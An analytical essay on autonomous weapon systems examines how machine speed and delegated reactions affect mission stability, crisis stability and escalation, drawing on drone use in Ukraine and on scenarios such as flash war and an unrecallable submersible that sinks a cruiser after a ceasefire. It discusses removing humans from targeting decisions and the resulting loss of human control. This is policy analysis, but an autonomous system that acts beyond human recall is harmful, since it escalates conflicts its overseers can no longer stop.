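# Mission Stability in Autonomous Military Systems: Machine Speed, Exposure and Escalation

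## What mission stability and crisis stability mean

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies and armies have used similar weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. More recently, small, cheap computers have given some of the same abilities to the drones that Russia and Ukraine use against each other. These machines can find a target and fire at it faster than an officer can read a message. Strategists disagree about how that speed affects the missions in which commanders use them and the danger of war between the states that own them.

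Suppose a reconnaissance drone is flying secretly near a hostile coast to record where the radars are. The recording is worth most if the other side never learns of it. Before take-off, the commander authorises the drone to attack any radar that begins to track it, without asking first. A radar lights up, the drone's software classifies it as a threat, and a small missile destroys it. The mission has now failed, because the radar's owner has a wrecked station, some missile fragments and good reason to think that somebody was watching. This happened without any malfunction, because the commander had authorised an attack that defeated the mission's purpose.

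The case is invented, but the ability behind it is old. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). The drone's shot was a delegated reaction, which is a response, such as returning fire, that people authorise in advance and the machine carries out by itself. The resulting harm was exposure, meaning that an action reveals to the adversary a position, presence, method or source that had been secret.

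### Who decides, and when

Every attack involves sensing, deciding and acting. A person or machine detects an object, decides whether it is a target and whether to attack it, and then attacks. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. Machines have long done much of the sensing and acting (a homing missile steers itself), so degrees of autonomy differ mainly in the deciding step.

Most of the vocabulary comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The machine may search, suggest and steer, but a person approves the targets, and scholars call this having a human "in the loop". Under supervised autonomy, the machine selects and attacks targets on its own while a person "on the loop" watches and can stop it if there is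 enough time. With a fully autonomous weapon, no person takes part between activation and attack.

Even then, according to the newsletter writer craigssmith in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, a human decides that the machine may attack anything it recognises inside a given area, instead of judging each particular vehicle. The human makes this decision earlier, before anyone knows what the machine will meet. The commander of the reconnaissance drone was in the same position, and the rule about radars may have looked sensible on the ground.

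*Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (Outlook India, 2026) notes that these are working labels, not agreed legal classes. A weapon's abilities do not settle which label fits it. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out an entire attack unaided, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call. A change of orders alone would put the Altius in a different class. Just Security gives a case in which the labels fail altogether. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt them one at a time, it is unclear whether a person selected those targets.

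American policy is changing. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The same month, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported on a revised targeting doctrine that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Humans would then supervise those actions rather than approve them, although a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Some analysts also want to widen the definition. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, whatever drone or missile carries out the strike.

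### Two kinds of stability

Mission stability is the degree to which a mission keeps serving its commander's purpose while machines sense, decide and react on their own. The phrase appears to have no settled definition. Writers on strategy usually use "stability" to describe relations between states. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017), for instance, distinguishes arms race stability (whether one side's new weapons provoke the other to build more) from crisis stability, and neither covers what happens to a single commander's plan. Mission stability is a useful concept because it separates a mission's outcome from a weapon's performance. A reconnaissance drone could hit every target and still fail to serve the commander's purpose.

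Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first. The idea comes from Cold War nuclear planning, and Altmann and Sauer take their wording from a 1985 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, then an advisory body to the US Congress. The report defined crisis stability as the degree to which the characteristics of strategic forces might, in a crisis, "reduce incentives to initiate the use of nuclear weapons". By this definition, weapons are destabilising if they add significant incentives to start a nuclear attack, "particularly to attack quickly before there is much time to collect reliable information" and to weigh the options.

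The definition combines an incentive to strike first with a shortage of time. The incentive is the advantage a side expects from attacking before it is attacked. It shrinks when the other side has a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons likely to survive an attack and strike back. The shortage of time was already severe in the Cold War. Missiles with several separately aimed warheads increased the fear of a first strike, and so the pressure to launch before the enemy's warheads landed, which left 10 to 30 minutes to act. The Office of Technology Assessment was writing about nuclear arms, but Altmann and Sauer find the same concern in the treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe, whose signatories committed to eliminating the capability for surprise attack.

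The danger in an unstable crisis is escalation, a rise in the violence or scope of a conflict. Escalation can turn peace into war, or a conventional war into a nuclear one. How it comes about matters a good deal for machines that react on their own.

In deliberate escalation, one side widens a conflict on purpose. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, was doing this knowingly and wanted Russia to know it. In August 2026 he told a reporter for AP's *Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea* (2026) that recent strikes were the first phase of a campaign to make Crimea unusable as a Russian staging ground.

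Escalation is inadvertent when a deliberate act crosses a line the actor did not know was there. Suppose the radar in the opening case was also part of the network that warns its owner of nuclear attack. The drone destroyed a threatening radar, as the commander intended, but the owner could see the loss as preparation for a much more serious attack.

Accidental escalation starts from an act that nobody intended. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 8, 2026* (2026), after a drone exploded in Bulgaria, the country's defence minister said the blast pointed to a large explosive charge, but he had no reason to think the incident was intentional. Ukraine denied targeting Bulgaria. Such an incident becomes accidental escalation if the affected country responds with force. Machines can also cause accidents of their own. The Federation of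 American Scientists (FAS) reported that the Pentagon's directive, when first issued in 2012, listed software errors, malfunctions, degraded communications and enemy cyberattacks among the causes of unintended attacks. If machines on both sides then react to each other faster than people can intervene, the result is what strategists call a flash war.

Mission stability and crisis stability are linked by what the adversary believes. The officers at the radar owner's headquarters do not know that the drone fired because of a rule set before take-off. They have lost a radar without warning, and air forces often destroy radars before sending in bombers, so they report an attack. Their leaders, who a day earlier faced a tense but quiet border, now have to ask whether more attacks are coming and whether they would lose the forces they need to respond if they waited. They may put aircraft on alert,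 retaliate, or strike first. The commander who sent the drone may have wanted none of this, but the other side cannot observe the commander's intentions.

Mission instability does not always lead to crisis instability. In an open war, where enemy drones are constantly overhead, the same shot might ruin the reconnaissance without changing relations between the two governments. A mission can also go exactly to plan and frighten the other side into attacking.

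### What is in use in 2026

The oldest machines of this sort are the automatic defences on ships and around bases, which identify, track and shoot at incoming missiles or mortar shells when people would be too slow. Altmann and Sauer call these weapons automatic rather than autonomous because they repeat set actions against objects, within tight limits and in fairly predictable surroundings. They concede that the boundary is blurred. Some of these defences also automatically fire back at the source of incoming fire, where there may be people.

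Drones that home on a target a person has chosen are now far more numerous. The pilot marks an object on the screen, the onboard computer tracks that patch of pixels, and the drone flies at the object even if jamming cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this "pixel lock", according to Krone's *KI am Schlachtfeld*. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that in one Ukrainian drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, the computer takes control for the last 500 metres, and that dozens of units already fly this model.

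The best-known figures on the effect of autonomous navigation come from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which covers events up to December 2024. It reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, so that one or two drones per target often suffice where eight or nine had been necessary. These claims are consistent, because if each drone succeeds with probability p, a unit needs on average 1/p drones for one success, which is five to ten at the lower rates and fewer than two at the higher. But the study rests on interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the equipment, and it counts a drone as successful if it arrives within a "reasonable radius" of the aim point. Use has grown quickly since.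 Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports a September 2026 statement by Ukraine's defence ministry that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, but it does not give the underlying count.

A person still picks the target for all of these drones. Two reports from mid-2026 describe drones that acted with more autonomy, though one report is better supported than the other.

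The weaker report concerns a Ukrainian test. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that around the middle of 2024 ten quadcopters flew to the front near Chasiv Yar, switched into a "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever they recognised inside a set area, with no video feed and no way for anyone to veto an attack. Nobody saw the drones kill anyone. Piloted drones sent afterwards found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*. The company concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them, but soldiers die in many other ways on such a heavily contested stretch of front. The claim has a single source, who sells drones, and Kyiv has not confirmed it, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026)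 points out. It also fits poorly with the CSIS study, which found no full autonomy on the Ukrainian battlefield at the end of 2024, although its interviewers could easily have missed a single trial with ten drones.

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times investigation, Kramer (2026) reported that Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators had concluded that operators programmed the drone to reach that station and that its software then chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The investigators found no antennas for contact with an operator. They found a cheap Nvidia minicomputer with terrain images for navigation and code that, they said, showed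 which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. The reporters photographed such computers in the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model.

That is good evidence that Russia is flying drones able to select their own targets. The evidence about the fatal drone is weaker. Meduza (2026) observed in *NYT*, a digest of the investigation, that the drone's wreckage does not appear in the article, and most of those who vouch for the reading of the code are officials of a country at war with Russia. The strike also falls close to a line that the Pentagon's definitions leave vague, because a person chose the petrol station and the machine chose the tank. It was still far from pixel lock, since no one had marked the object that the drone tried to hit.

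The investigators could establish this much only because nobody had encrypted the computer. Ukrainian developers encrypt their software to keep Russia from copying it, according to CSIS. Hindustan Times notes that a drone that homes on a target a person has chosen can have the same airframe, camera and processor as one that selects its own. A government that recovers an encrypted module, or only fragments, will therefore often be unable to tell whether a person ordered the attack or a program selected the target, and its leaders will have to decide how to respond without knowing.

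## The case that machine speed destabilises conflicts

A government that has just lost a radar needs time to examine the wreckage and ask the other side whether somebody made a mistake. Some strategists think fast machines are dangerous mainly because armies will give up this time. In their account, each government takes steps that make military sense, but together those steps leave nobody able to stop a fight that began by mistake, even if nobody wants a war.

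### How the decision passes to machines

The argument begins with who wins a single engagement. A remotely piloted aircraft must send pictures to its operator and wait for a command. An aircraft that needs no command avoids that delay, as Altmann and Sauer point out, and with no pilot on board it can also turn harder than a human body could bear. In The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael Carl Haas of ETH Zurich quotes a much stronger forecast from Michael Byrnes, who expects that one autonomous fighter with a few hundred rounds and enough fuel could destroy an entire fleet of manned aircraft.

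That may be exaggerated, but navies accepted the basic point long ago when they gave ships automatic defences against missiles. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) describes one such system, the American Phalanx gun.

Rivals then have a reason to delegate in other kinds of fighting too. In March 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would delegate authority to machines only where events move too fast for people to react, as in cyber and electronic warfare. But Altmann and Sauer report that he conceded a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that Washington would then have to decide how to compete. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quotes Work asking how the United States should respond if its competitors' "Terminators"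 turned out to decide faster, "even if they're bad". An army can lose to a faster opponent that makes worse decisions, so it may take people out of the loop even if its officers would rather keep them there.

Paul Scharre, a vice president of CNAS who previously worked at the Pentagon, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that each side has to go faster to keep up with the other. Leys calls autonomy both a cause and an effect of the increasing speed of warfare. Under the same pressure, a government may field a system before it has been tested enough because it fears that its rival is about to field one. Some Chinese scholars use the term battlefield "singularity", and some Americans use "hyperwar", for the end of this process, when fighting is too fast for people to control.

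### A false alarm with nobody to question it

Cold War warning systems sometimes gave false alarms. Altmann and Sauer report that one system registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as a nuclear attack, and that on another occasion someone accidentally fed a training tape into the live system. In 1983 a Soviet system reported incoming American missiles, but the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the equipment had malfunctioned. He was right, and Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system. Even the short warning times of the Cold War left people time to question an alarm.

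Altmann and Sauer then ask what would happen if there were no time to check. They imagine a severe political crisis in which both sides think war may break out and have placed swarms of armed drones close to each other. At that distance, the control software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of attack, either by evading or by shooting back before it loses its own drones. The software could mistake a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket and open fire. An unexpected turn by the other swarm or a simple malfunction could have the same effect.

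The second swarm is now under real attack. Its sensors correctly detect incoming fire and it fires back, which appears to confirm to the first swarm that the glint was a rocket. Better sensors would make the first mistake less likely, but they would not stop the exchange once it had started. Reflected sunlight also caused a false alarm in a Cold War warning system, but in the swarm case nobody has time to question the alarm.

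Engineers cannot easily test in advance how two opposing programs will interact, because one of them belongs to the enemy. Leys argues that the problem may also persist because a predictable system is easy for a more adaptable enemy to beat, so competing armies will accept some unpredictability in their own machines. Because armies keep replacing these machines, lessons from an encounter between two old systems may not apply to the next pair.

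Commercial software has already produced exchanges of this sort. In April 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs, reacting to each other on Amazon, pushed an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million before one of the sellers noticed. Nobody had bought the book. In the stock market crash of May 2010, high-speed trading programs did more damage before automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. Scharre drew on that crash in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) to warn that a "flash war" would be disastrous. Regulators can take a stock offline when its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no such fail-safe. Altmann and Sauer add that an exchange has an authority that can make every trader obey the same rules, but states have no such authority above them.

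Escalation can happen without a false alarm. CNAS points out that a human soldier can make sense of an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A machine follows its rule regardless, as the drone at the coastal radar did, so leaders who send autonomous systems into a crisis limit their own options. In a tense border region where patrols from both sides meet regularly, one misjudged rule can cause an incident between two governments.

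### Cheap swarms and planned attacks

Altmann and Sauer also argue that, apart from the risk of accidents, swarms will make governments more inclined to attack deliberately. Unmanned weapons spare the attacker's soldiers, which makes using force politically easier, especially in democracies. These weapons can also be cheap. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 Perdix micro-drones, and it expects to 3D-print such machines in large batches. A swarm can attack from many directions at once and overwhelm the defence. Altmann and Sauer concede that none of these features alone would be radically new, and that a weapon's cheapness does not by itself make anyone use it, but they believe the combination gives a strong incentive to attack first.

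A small drone could carry at most a few hundred grams of explosive, which is little against a tank but may be enough against a political leader, an antenna or the air intake of a bunker. Swarms of such drones could threaten the delivery systems and command posts of nuclear forces. Altmann and Sauer expect the mere possibility of such an attack to make nuclear-armed states more nervous and distrustful, even if the attacker has no confidence of disarming its enemy.

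This second argument counts against swarms in general more than against fast decisions, because a slow swarm that cost little and risked no lives would tempt a government almost as much. Altmann and Sauer also say that the dangers they describe do not arise when only one side has autonomous weapons. That is convincing for the accidental exchange, which takes two swarms, but much less convincing for the planned attack, because a government with swarms has more to gain from surprising an enemy that has none.

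Both authors belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and they end their article by calling for a ban. They support their swarm scenario, a thought experiment, with comparisons to markets and early-warning systems, but offer no military case in which machines have escalated against each other.

### The fear of being too slow

Autonomous weapons could make a crisis more dangerous without firing. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes much of the danger to the fear of being too slow. His article *When Speed Kills* (2019) studies the greater operational speed of autonomous weapons and the reduced human control over battlefield choices, according to GovAI's summary, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. Horowitz observed at a seminar that a country fighting at machine speed may win or lose sooner (Sullivan, *NTI Seminar*,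 Nuclear Threat Initiative).

Leaders who expect to lose that quickly may prepare in dangerous ways. They may adopt launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles in response to an alarm before any warhead has landed, or authorise officers in advance to launch. Horowitz thought this fear could even lead them to automate a first strike. Leaders would take these steps because they expected wars to be fast, perhaps years before anyone had fought a fast war.

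Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, called the underlying mechanism the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He illustrated it with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Each would be happy to see the other leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to fire.

An example with invented numbers helps show the effect of speed. Suppose a country loses 0 if there is peace, 40 if it strikes first, since the enemy can still hit back with whatever survives, and 100 if it is struck first. Let p be the probability, as its leaders see it, that the enemy is about to attack. The expected loss from waiting is then 100p, while the loss from striking is 40 whatever the enemy was planning. To minimise their expected loss, the leaders attack if they think the chance of an enemy attack is above 40 percent.

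Now suppose both sides acquire machines that can wreck air bases and command posts before anyone can move the aircraft or reach the president. The loss from being struck first rises to 200, and the threshold falls to 40/200, or 20 percent. Leaders who put the danger at 25 percent and would previously have waited will now attack, although the enemy has done nothing new and their hostility towards it has not grown.

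Each side can also make this calculation from the other's position. Suppose one country's leaders see a 15 percent chance that the enemy has already decided to attack for reasons of its own, which is below both thresholds. They also think that if the enemy has not decided to attack, there is a 10 percent chance that it will strike anyway because it is afraid of them. That adds a tenth of the remaining 85 percent, for a total of 23.5 percent. They would have waited under the old threshold, but 23.5 percent exceeds the new threshold of 20 percent, so they strike. The enemy's leaders know that the threshold has fallen, so they have more to fear, and it becomes harder to believe that the chance of their striking out of fear is only 10 percent.

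Speed lowers the threshold only if it hurts the victim more than the attacker, because the threshold is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first. If the victim's own machines could reply so fast that the loss from striking first rose to 80, the threshold would return to 40 percent. If the other side had a secure second-strike force, that loss might be 180, and leaders would have to be 90 percent sure of an attack before striking first made sense.

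Those who expect speed to destabilise crises think it favours the attacker. Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the speed of AI could put the defender at a distinct disadvantage and so give states more reason to strike a technologically superior rival first. He is especially worried about drones that could find missile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines, because a state that owned these weapons might then feel it had to use them or lose them. Experts disagree about whether drones have the batteries and sensors to track submarines across an ocean, but Johnson thinks the perception that they could would be enough to destabilise a crisis.

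Haas describes how such a fear might play out between two air forces. Autonomous aircraft are easy to destroy while parked at their base but may be very hard to find once they are in the air and acting on their own. The enemy therefore has a reason to hit them early, which gives their owner a reason to activate them early, and the enemy responds by activating its own. Haas adds that designers could avoid some of these vulnerabilities, for instance by not relying on a few exposed centres to programme the machines. He does not think autonomous weapons have to give either side a clear advantage from moving first.

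Secrecy makes it harder for every state to judge the risk of attack. *When Speed Kills* stresses that states are uncertain about what autonomous weapons can do and that the weapons' programming is opaque. Satellites can count an enemy's bombers but can't show how they are programmed to react, so leaders may assume the worst about both the chance of an attack and its cost.

### Weapons that nobody can call back

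Leys invents five crises to explore what autonomous weapons would change. In the fifth, the trouble comes after the fighting has stopped. The war begins with a shot much like the one at the coastal radar. During a period of tension, an autonomous American aircraft classifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defence system as hostile and fires first. The clash destroys both machines and their logs, so neither government can find out why the machines acted as they did, and each accuses the other of provoking the clash.

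In the first days of a war between the United States and China, the two countries destroy much of each other's satellite communications and command network in the Pacific. The United States has already sent a handful of stealthy autonomous submersibles to patrol the South China Sea, with orders to sink any Chinese naval ship they meet. Two weeks later the United Nations brokers a ceasefire. One of the submersibles, which is out of contact and has not learned of the ceasefire, sinks a Chinese cruiser in the Strait of Malacca. American officials have to admit that they cannot call off the others until they restore their satellites, and China breaks off the negotiations.

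The submersible followed its orders exactly, but their purpose had changed while it was under water and nobody could update it. Leys draws on another of Schelling's ideas, that coercion needs credible assurances as well as credible threats. An enemy has little reason to stop fighting if it expects to suffer just as much afterwards. He compares the submersibles with the Japanese soldiers who went on fighting long after the Second World War. Those men could do little damage, so they did not make Japan's promise of peace less believable, but a machine that can sink a cruiser could undermine such a promise. A rival that knows such machines are at sea may doubt a promise of restraint even before any ship is sunk.

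Haas notes that crewed submarines routinely present the same risk, and cites HMS Conqueror's sinking of the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano in the 1982 Falklands War. He thinks autonomous aircraft could differ significantly because they would operate deep over the enemy's home territory, sometimes out of contact for twelve hours or more. Leys's scenario also relies on an order with no expiry date. The navy could have programmed the submersibles to stop attacking after a few days without contact, but it would then have lost them as weapons when its communications were down and it needed them most. An admiral who expected a long war might well refuse to set such a limit.

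### The view in 2026 and what it assumes

The argument has spread beyond specialist journals. In October 2026 Robin Geiss, director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), briefed journalists at UN headquarters. According to Eurasia Review's *AI On Track To ‘Crowd Out’ Human Decision-Making In Warfare*, he said that AI was shortening the time between identifying a target and striking it, and that opaque systems were raising the risk of error, miscalculation and unintended escalation.

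The Economist took a similar line in a December editorial that Infobae published in Spanish. It expects armies that use AI to defeat those that do not, so it thinks governments will let machines make at least some military decisions. Fighting between two such armies could then escalate too quickly for people to stop it. The Economist considers the hope that robots will strengthen defenders and deter invasions, but finds the pessimistic case more convincing. The editorial opens with the false alarm of 1983, which illustrates the value of a human check but is not evidence that armies will remove it.

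Whether militaries would remove people from these decisions is the least certain part of the argument. Horowitz, writing seven years after *When Speed Kills*, gives two reasons for doubt: militaries want systems that work, and leaders dislike limiting their own choices about escalation. CNAS accepts the first point but thinks that armies arguably put safety second when they fear falling behind, and that this pressure has historically been strongest just before and during wars. If that is right, militaries would decide to remove people under the pressure of a crisis, when doing so is most dangerous.

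Besides fast machines, the swarm scenario requires governments to station rival swarms within reach of each other during a crisis and authorise both to fire without human approval. The exchange would then have to spread. Small drones carry little explosive and little battery power, and two swarms that destroyed each other over the sea would leave wreckage and alarm both governments. Unless other machines had standing orders to join in, people would make the next decision, and they might have hours to do so.

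The first-strike calculation requires only that leaders believe speed favours the attacker. They may be wrong, since nobody outside the rival's armed forces knows how well its machines work, but Horowitz thinks states act on perception rather than reality here. A government that overestimates its rival's machines could still lower its threshold for striking first from 40 percent to 20.

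## The case that autonomous systems can calm a crisis

Fear of a surprise attack can lead leaders to strike first, but they have less reason to do so if such an attack would do them less harm, or if they have longer to find out whether one is coming. Some people who worry about machine speed also think automation could help. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) expect that automation, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable and give decision-makers more time in a crisis. Others hope that machines without fear will hold their fire, that cheap defences will make attack less attractive, or that the possibility of a malfunction will give leaders an excuse to back down.

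### Machines that can afford to wait

Schelling's householder may shoot the burglar because he is afraid of being shot. A machine sent downstairs in his place would have no life to protect, and he could tell it to wait and see what the burglar did. A soldier on a disputed border has the householder's problem, because he may die if he hesitates when a stranger lifts something that might be a rifle. A commander can order a robot at the same post to hold fire until someone shoots at it, because waiting risks only the robot.

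According to Altmann and Sauer, proponents of autonomous weapons hope that machines without fear or stress will not overreact and could delay returning fire. The idea comes from a debate about the ethics of war. Robert Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* presents much of that debate as two rounds between Ron Arkin, an influential advocate of autonomous weapons, and his critics. Advocates there hoped for fewer atrocities, but the same reasoning applies to a crisis between states. If one patrol fires by mistake and the other can take the hit without firing back, people get to make the next decision, and the exchange between swarms that Altmann and Sauer fear never starts. Losing a drone may also anger a government less than losing a pilot would, an idea that researchers have tested in experiments.

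People who rely on a fearless machine can still be afraid. Leys explains that the Phalanx gun can fire automatically because waiting for a crew member's approval could be fatal to the ship. A commander whose swarm is the country's best protection in the first hour of a war would be just as reluctant to let the enemy shoot first. Fear also holds soldiers back at times, and Salinas (2024), in *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead to More Terrifying Wars?*, warns that weapons able to kill without fear could do catastrophic damage.

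Supporters can reply that commanders need not give every machine the same orders. A navy could let its guns fire at incoming missiles and still order its unmanned patrol boats not to fire back when hit. The boats would follow that order even at the worst point in a crisis, when a frightened recruit might shoot. But the order calms the other side only if the other side knows about it. The navy could announce it, though its rival might then sink the boats without fear of return fire.

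Experience with fielded weapons provides little evidence on whether autonomous systems can calm a crisis. The automatic defences on ships and around bases shoot at missiles and shells, which nobody wants them to spare. Machines that would hold fire where a soldier would have shot are still only design proposals.

### Earlier warning and more time

In a crisis, staff spend some of the available time collecting reports, comparing them and passing them up the chain of command. If software cuts this work from ten minutes to two, leaders gain eight minutes to think. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that automation could also search far more data than analysts can read, and pick out unusual military movements even when nobody has specified what to look for. A search that finds nothing may reassure leaders that no attack is coming. A rival that expects its preparations to be noticed also has less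 hope of surprise.

Communications matter for a similar reason. Leaders who fear that the enemy will cut them off from their forces may give an order early, while they still can. Horowitz and colleagues propose long-endurance unmanned aircraft that relay messages if the satellites fail, and networks that repair themselves after jamming. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, similarly argue that satellites relieve some of the pressure to decide quickly by giving staffs and politicians data and extra time. Their article introduces a set of essays that are mostly pessimistic about new weapons.

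The Soviet Union may have taken this reasoning to an extreme. Former Soviet officers have described a system called Perimeter, which leaders could switch on in a crisis. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it then lost contact with the General Staff, it would wait between 15 minutes and an hour, then pass the authority to launch to duty officers in a bunker. Accounts differ on how automatic it was and whether it entered service. According to those officers, it was meant to reassure Soviet leaders, who would not have to launch on an ambiguous warning if they knew that somebody could retaliate after their deaths. Moscow never told the Americans about it, which would make little sense if its purpose was to deter them. But once the system had acted, a few officers in a bunker would decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, without the usual layers of command above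 them.

Better warning depends on good data, but there is none on preparations for a nuclear attack by one nuclear-armed state on another, because no one has ever observed them. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that a machine-learning program could at best report that something was unusual. Even perfect observation might not show whether a country planned to strike first, since those preparations can look much like preparations to retaliate.

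During the Cold War the KGB also built software of this kind, a program called VRYAN that compared Soviet and American strength so that the Soviet leadership would know when it needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send in reports that fitted their leaders' existing belief that the United States was seeking the ability to win with a first strike. The program turned those reports into numbers that seemed to confirm the belief, and this added information made the leaders more afraid. In 1983, when NATO held a command exercise called Able Archer, Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some of its forces because it feared the exercise was cover for a real attack.

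People may also stop questioning a system that is usually right. Early in the Iraq War, in 2003, crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say, but they trusted the radar system's mistaken signals, and army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot units. A warning system that works well through years of peace could earn the same trust without ever being tested in a crisis.

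Horowitz and colleagues reply that designers can address this problem. In 1983, Petrov's screen displayed the words "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had detected only a flash of light. A screen that showed only the flash would have left the interpretation to him. This design is safer, but the officer needs time to interpret the signal, which uses up some of the time that automation saves.

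A harder problem is that the governments with the least time to decide are the most likely to automate badly. Horowitz and colleagues expect countries that trust their second-strike forces to be cautious with the technology, and countries that doubt them to accept more risk. Horowitz and colleagues also report that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, the opposite of the American priority, and that China is investing heavily in AI to help avoid that. Software tuned to avoid missing an attack will raise more false alarms.

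Computers have helped with nuclear warning and the transmission of orders for decades (an American system for sending launch messages came into service in 1968). The newer benefits are much less certain. Horowitz and colleagues call many of them "speculative", and seven years later Horowitz still found too little evidence to judge empirically how AI affects nuclear stability. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their 2024 view that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks.

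### Cheap defences and the first-strike calculation

Better defence directly raises the threshold for striking first. In the earlier example, a country lost 40 if it struck first and 100 if it was struck first, so the threshold was 40 percent. Suppose the country surrounds its air bases and command posts with cheap autonomous interceptors that halve the damage from a surprise attack. Its loss from being struck first falls to 50, and the threshold rises to 40/50, or 80 percent. Leaders whose estimate had reached 23.5 percent are now far below it.

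The enemy's leaders can work this out too, so they have less reason to expect an attack made out of fear, and less reason to make one. If the chance that they would strike out of fear fell from 10 percent to 1 percent, the first country's estimate of the danger would fall from 23.5 percent to just under 16, just as a rise in that chance would increase it.

All this assumes that the interceptors stop only the enemy's opening blow. They might also stop its retaliation, which is what deters a first strike. If they halved the loss from retaliation too, from 40 to 20, the threshold would return to 40 percent (20/50). Retaliation by a damaged force is probably weaker and easier to stop than a planned attack, so the loss might fall to 10 and the threshold to 20 percent, the same as when speed favoured the attacker. Missile defence worried Cold War strategists for this reason, and Altmann and Sauer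 list it among the developments that threatened stability then.

*Swords and Shields*, by Zachary Kallenborn, gives several reasons to think autonomy might favour defence. A defensive weapon does not have to travel and can be designed for ground its owner already knows, so it should cost less than an offensive one. Machines that recognise targets are also easy to confuse in unfamiliar places, and the defender has more control over the surroundings. When Russia took its Uran-9 robotic combat vehicle to Syria, it had trouble spotting enemies more than 1.25 miles away and could not use its weapons while moving.

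Trinkunas and Lin add that defenders may be able to fool the attacker's surveillance. Protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 dazzled cameras with handheld lasers and hid their faces behind masks and umbrellas. A country that could use similar methods to protect its mobile nuclear missiles would need to hide only enough launchers to make an attacker doubt that a first strike would succeed.

The best evidence comes from Ukraine. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (August 2026), Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang observed that cheap drones and sensors covering the whole front had made massed armoured assaults ruinous, which suggests an advantage for the defender. Trinkunas and Lin credit Ukraine with inflicting more than a million Russian casualties, destroying over ten thousand armoured vehicles, and keeping a much larger country from controlling the air. They think this may make other aggressors hesitate.

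It is weaker evidence for autonomy than it looks. Those totals include losses to Western anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles, and people have chosen the targets of nearly all the drones. The losses also came after Russia had invaded, so they show that drones can inflict heavy losses on an attacker, not that they can prevent an attack. And they mostly concern the capture of ground, whereas the first-strike calculation depends on how much damage a surprise attack can do to air bases, command posts and missiles. Drones can also strike at long range, as Ukraine's have been doing against oil installations deep inside Russia.

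Kempkey and colleagues call the direction of the offence-defence balance "genuinely unsettled", and think AI could yet tip it towards the attacker. Kallenborn points out that armies are developing swarms to overwhelm air defences, and that a defensive weapon can protect an invading column as well as a town. The best reply is that an aggressor usually wants more than wrecked air bases. If it expects its tanks to be stopped at the border, a successful surprise attack gains it much less, even if the attack has become easier. That reply works for wars over territory, but it does little to reassure a government that fears for its nuclear forces. In a nuclear crisis, both sides would need to believe in the defence before it changed their calculations. Nobody has yet fielded the fully autonomous swarms needed to test either argument.

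### Malfunction as a way out

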